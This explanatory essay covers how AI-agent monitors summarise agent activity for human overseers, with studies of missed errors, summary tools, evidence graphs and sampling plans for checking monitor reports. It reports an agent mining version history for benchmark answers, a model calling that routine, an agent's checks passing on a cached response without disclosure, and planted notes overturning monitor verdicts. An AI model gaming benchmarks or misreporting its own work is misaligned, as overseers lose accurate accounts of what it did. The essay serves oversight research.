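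Layered summaries helped modestly in an outside test. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models monitor agents carrying out harmful tasks on a computer. The monitors averaged 77% accuracy. Layered summaries improved performance by up to 13%, but the researchers still considered the monitoring unreliable.

A good summary also helps only if it reaches an overseer. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, which examines how AI companies monitor their internal agents after the agents have acted, points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag planted examples of harmful behavior, but not how many of those examples get through later filters to a human reviewer. Some activity may not be monitored at all. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that such monitoring now covers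 "most other forms" of the company's internal agent use, so some forms are still not covered. A monitoring report should state what share of the activity it covers.

### What people miss in a long trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people review an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface in which an agent browses the web and lists its steps, with summaries between them and screenshots alongside.

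In the first study, people missed small errors in the long display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth ticket price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

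In the second study, people judged finished answers using three hand-made summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be right.

| Display | Wrong answers caught (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39 | 92 | 391 |
| Text with citations | 52 | 83 | 390 |
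| Specification | 65 | 100 | 525 |

Each display came with different tasks, so a display could have ranked higher because its questions were easier. The reasons people gave are more useful than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Visiting the right website and searching its directory is a sensible plan, but the agent can still misread the page. A summary that lists sensible steps gives the overseer evidence about the plan, but the error may be in how the agent carried it out.

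The third study added an improved specification to the ordinary display. The specification marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. It listed the agent's assumptions, such as choosing a museum membership without guest passes, and linked every item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary display for four and the new one for four.

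| | Ordinary display | New display | Effect size *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when the person caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results, with a small correction for sample size. For confidence after a missed error, it works out as

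$$g \approx 0.96 \times \frac{4.82 - 3.64}{1.34} \approx 0.85.$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The well-known speed improvement of 0.65 applies only to trials in which people correctly caught an error. Over all trials, the new display saved about 12 seconds.

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 right judgments out of 48 with the ordinary display and 37 with the new one. The published averages also imply that the new display made no difference to catching errors in this sample, since people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra right judgments came from correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display. People who missed an error were more confident that nothing was wrong when they used the new display.

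### What twelve participants can show

A study with 12 people is good at revealing that a problem exists. If a display misleads a quarter of its readers, the chance that at least one of 12 will be misled is

$$1 - 0.75^{12} \approx 97\%.$$

The first study's sample was large enough to show that people overlook an estimated ticket price, but the study is weak evidence of how often they do.

Small studies are much worse at comparing two displays. The interval for time includes zero, so the new display may not have helped people catch errors faster. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. "About the same" describes what these 12 people did, and a larger study could still find a real effect in either direction.

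The rise in confidence is the most worrying result, but it comes from only 22 missed errors, 11 with each display. The interval barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats judgments by the same person as if they came from different people. The result was also one of several comparisons, any of which might have stood out by chance. It is a reason to test whether a new display creates false confidence, but not enough to assume that every list of requirements will.

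A plausible explanation is that the display's annotations, which the researchers wrote by hand, followed the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly reported that a requirement was met, the display showed a green check mark beside it. The display was in effect the agent's report on itself in a more convincing format. A monitor that compared each requirement with the screenshots might have done better, but the study didn't test one.

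Participants could also use a browser, and many simply redid the task, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention an even smaller study, of four software engineers, whose attention declined as a task went on.

### When a shorter record works better

People struggle to review long traces, and a summary can make problems easier to find. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that summarizes each action an agent takes, leaving out project-specific details. The tool places similar actions close together on a map and highlights those that are more common in one group of traces than in the others. A person then opens individual points, reads the original actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

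They used the tool to find a previously unknown flaw in a coding benchmark. The benchmark removed code from software projects and asked agents to rewrite it, but the original code was still in each project's version history. One model's map had an unusual cluster of commands that searched this history. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

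Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions someone would have to read, in the order the tool suggests, before reaching a real problem. On one set of logs, the first problem came at position 3 on average with summaries. When they grouped the raw actions without summarizing them, it came at position 31, no better than reading in random order (29). Summaries helped less on the other two sets, where they moved the first problem from position 3 to 1 and from 8 to 4. A rule-based program decided what counted as a problem, so these figures don't measure how quickly a person would recognize one.

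A related case shows why it matters to leave the verdict to a person. Claude Opus 4.6 described a command that retrieved the answer from a project's history as "a routine investigation step." It recognized the problem only after the researchers gave it a report of the flaw. If a monitor had attached that first verdict to its summary, an overseer might never have looked at the command.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) keeps verdicts out of the monitoring record. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, read each trajectory once and wrote a chronological record of about 1,100 tokens, covering what the agent did, to whom or what, in what amounts, and with what result. The model wasn't told which rules the record would later be used to check, and it was instructed to leave out judgments. The same model then received one rule at a time, such as a ban on emailing anyone the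 user hadn't mentioned, and rated how suspicious the record looked. For comparison, it also rated the full trajectories.

The researchers scored both methods by AUC, the chance that a rule-breaking trajectory gets a higher rating than one that follows the rules. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 900 trajectories and eight sets of rules, the record matched or beat the full trajectory on every set, and four of the differences were statistically significant. The table shows five of the eight sets and, in the last row, a separate test in which the record did worse.

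| Trajectories and rules | Record | Full trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, rules about one action | 0.889 | 0.884 |
| Office tasks, same rules in plain language | 0.894 | 0.847 |
| Office tasks, rules that combine several facts | 0.777 | 0.703 |
| Airline and retail service, rules about one action | 0.938 | 0.830 |
| Airline and retail service, same rules in plain language | 0.920 | 0.769 |
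| Computer use | 0.770 | 0.896 |

In the computer-use tasks, the evidence was mostly in long files and command outputs, which the record did not reproduce. The record also did worse (by 0.127) on two rules that depended on what a message said, such as a ban on sharing someone's private information. In telephone support logs, where customers also took actions, the record often omitted who had done what, which led to false alarms.

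For an overseer to check a report, it had to keep the details of each action with that action. In an audit of 611 actions on the office tasks, the prose account kept the recipient, amount or file name with the action 71% of the time. A record with seven fixed sections, written by the same model, did so 30% of the time. In one case, the record merged ten purchases into a single line without the amounts, so nobody could have used it to check a spending limit.

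Using the record also takes fewer tokens than rereading when there are several rules to check. Checking eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per office trajectory, including the tokens used to write the record, compared with 240,000 for rereading. For a single rule, rereading took slightly fewer tokens.

Part of the advantage probably came from organizing the evidence. When the model had to list the relevant actions before judging a full trajectory, the researchers no longer found a significant difference. They didn't compare records with and without verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show that omitting verdicts improved accuracy. They omitted verdicts because a reader might otherwise copy a judgment made before the rule existed. The planted notes that overturned model judges' correct verdicts suggest this danger is real.

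### Keeping every finding linked to its evidence

A short record can't supply a fact that its writer left out. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, keep the original evidence within reach by organizing it into a graph. An ordinary program builds the graph without any help from a model:

1. It divides a trajectory or a set of code files into pieces of evidence, each with an identifier, its original content and its location.
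2. It groups the pieces that belong to one behavior. In a trajectory, these are a request, the agent's action and the response.
3. It groups related behaviors and records how the groups are connected.
4. It presents the parts that are relevant to the task, with references to the original text or code.

A monitoring model reads this presentation, looks for decisions that the user should know about, and cites the evidence for each.

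One of the tests used 100 software projects. In each, the researchers had made five changes that broke the written requirements but not the existing tests. For example, a program that was supposed to count only exact answers as correct might now accept answers with a similar meaning. The monitor had to find the changed code and explain what was different. These are the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0 to 1:

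| Measure | Original files | Behavior graph |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the changed lines of code | 0.464 | 0.671 |
| Correct location, according to model judges | 0.428 | 0.570 |
| Correct explanation of the change, according to model judges | 0.598 | 0.598 |

The graph made the evidence much easier for the model to find but didn't help the model understand it. The pattern was similar, though the gains were smaller, when GPT-5.6 Sol looked for questionable decisions in real coding sessions. It cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions with the graph and 55% without it, while its score for describing the decision hardly changed (0.493 with the graph and 0.480 without). A monitor that links to the right line of code may therefore still have misinterpreted it.

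The researchers also connected the graph to a coding agent and tried it on five research tasks with known problems. In one, the agent's checks of an online service had passed because they reused a saved response. With the graph, the agent disclosed that it had not tested the live connection. Without it, the agent disclosed none of the five problems. The researchers chose the cases, so the results illustrate what the method can do but don't measure how often it works.

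The readers in both experiments, with the records and with the graph, were models. People tire sooner and open fewer links, but they may also know which facts matter to their organization. A test with people would help show whether the results hold for human readers.

In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), machine-learning researchers look for errors in a paper written by an agent. All get the paper and its code, and some also get a model that can search the agent's records.

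### A procedure for writing the report

These results support a procedure with six steps, although nobody has tested all six together.

1. **Separate observations from inferences.** "The log has no entries between 02:10 and 02:50" is an observation, and "the server restarted" is an inference. Give each its own sentence, and keep amounts, names and files with the actions they belong to.
2. **State what the monitor did not examine.** Give the number of files or interactions it skipped and anything it looked for but could not find. One participant in the Microsoft studies preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find.
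3. **Leave out the verdict or put it last.** A monitor may need to rank reports so that the urgent ones reach a person first. The ranking can set the order of the queue without appearing above the evidence.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a system in which a model flags possible problems and a person confirms or dismisses each one. Each claim in a monitoring report should link to its source, using a quotation that a program has matched to the original, or a search record if the claim is that something is missing. The system in *Insights Generator* (2026) requires a trajectory's identifier and a verbatim quotation for every piece of evidence. It also labels each hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, so a monitor can report a search that settled nothing. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend storing the full trajectories even after writing records of them, and having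 a person read the original before any decision with serious consequences. Records can contain personal data, so they need the same access controls as the originals. The overseer should also check a random sample of claims, and should decide how many to check before reading the report.

For the earlier search for tampering, a report might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed | The monitor searched 90 of 300 log files for deleted entries and changed permissions, and found none (search record). One file has no entries between 02:10 and 02:50 (link). |
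| Inferred | A restart could explain the gap. The monitor found no record of one. |
| Not examined | 210 files, including every log from the backup server. |
| Assessment | The search does not rule out tampering. The backup server's logs are the next place to look. |

An overseer who reads only the last row still learns that the search was incomplete. The third row shows what it would take to finish the search.

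### How many claims to check

Suppose an overseer picks claims at random from a month of monitoring reports and compares each with its source. If a share $p$ of all claims is wrong, the chance of finding no errors among $n$ claims is

$$P(\text{no errors}) = (1 - p)^n.$$

If 5% of the claims were wrong, the chance of finding no errors among 59 would be

$$0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%.$$

With a higher error rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. So if 59 random claims show no error, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. With 58 claims, the chance would be 5.1%, just short of the standard. Stricter limits require many more checks:

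| To show that the error rate is below | Claims to check, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Readers needed nine seconds to check a claim with Guan's quotations and 31 seconds with ordinary citations. At those rates, 59 checks would take about nine minutes with the quotations and half an hour with ordinary citations.

If the sample contains an error, the overseer can't discard that claim and draw another. A plan that allows for one error needs 93 claims to support the same conclusion, and the overseer has to choose that plan at the start. Extending the sample only after finding an error makes a bad set of reports more likely to pass.

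The calculation also assumes that the checker recognizes every wrong claim. If the checker catches only 80% of them, a clean sample of 59 shows that the rate of detectable errors is below 5%, and the true rate could be as high as 6.25% (5% / 0.8). Errors also tend to cluster, because one misread log can produce several wrong claims, so drawing the 59 claims from many reports works better than drawing them from one or two.

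A low error rate can still leave serious mistakes. A 5% error rate among 1,000 claims means 50 are wrong, and a random sample of 59 could easily miss the one claim that led someone to shut down a service. An overseer should check every claim that would change a decision and use the random sample for the rest.

Checking a sample of the report's claims can't reveal what the report left out. To find omissions, the overseer also needs to read a random sample of the trajectories, including ones the monitor didn't flag, and ask whether the report should have mentioned anything in them. The same formula applies, so 59 trajectories without a serious omission would put the rate of such omissions below 5%.

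A monitor's good reputation can tempt an overseer to skip these checks. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model reviewed drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When the researchers told it that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs reached the client with wrong figures. When they told it the true rate, it looked something up in every review, and no wrong figures reached the client. The study was small and tested only one model, but the reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed.
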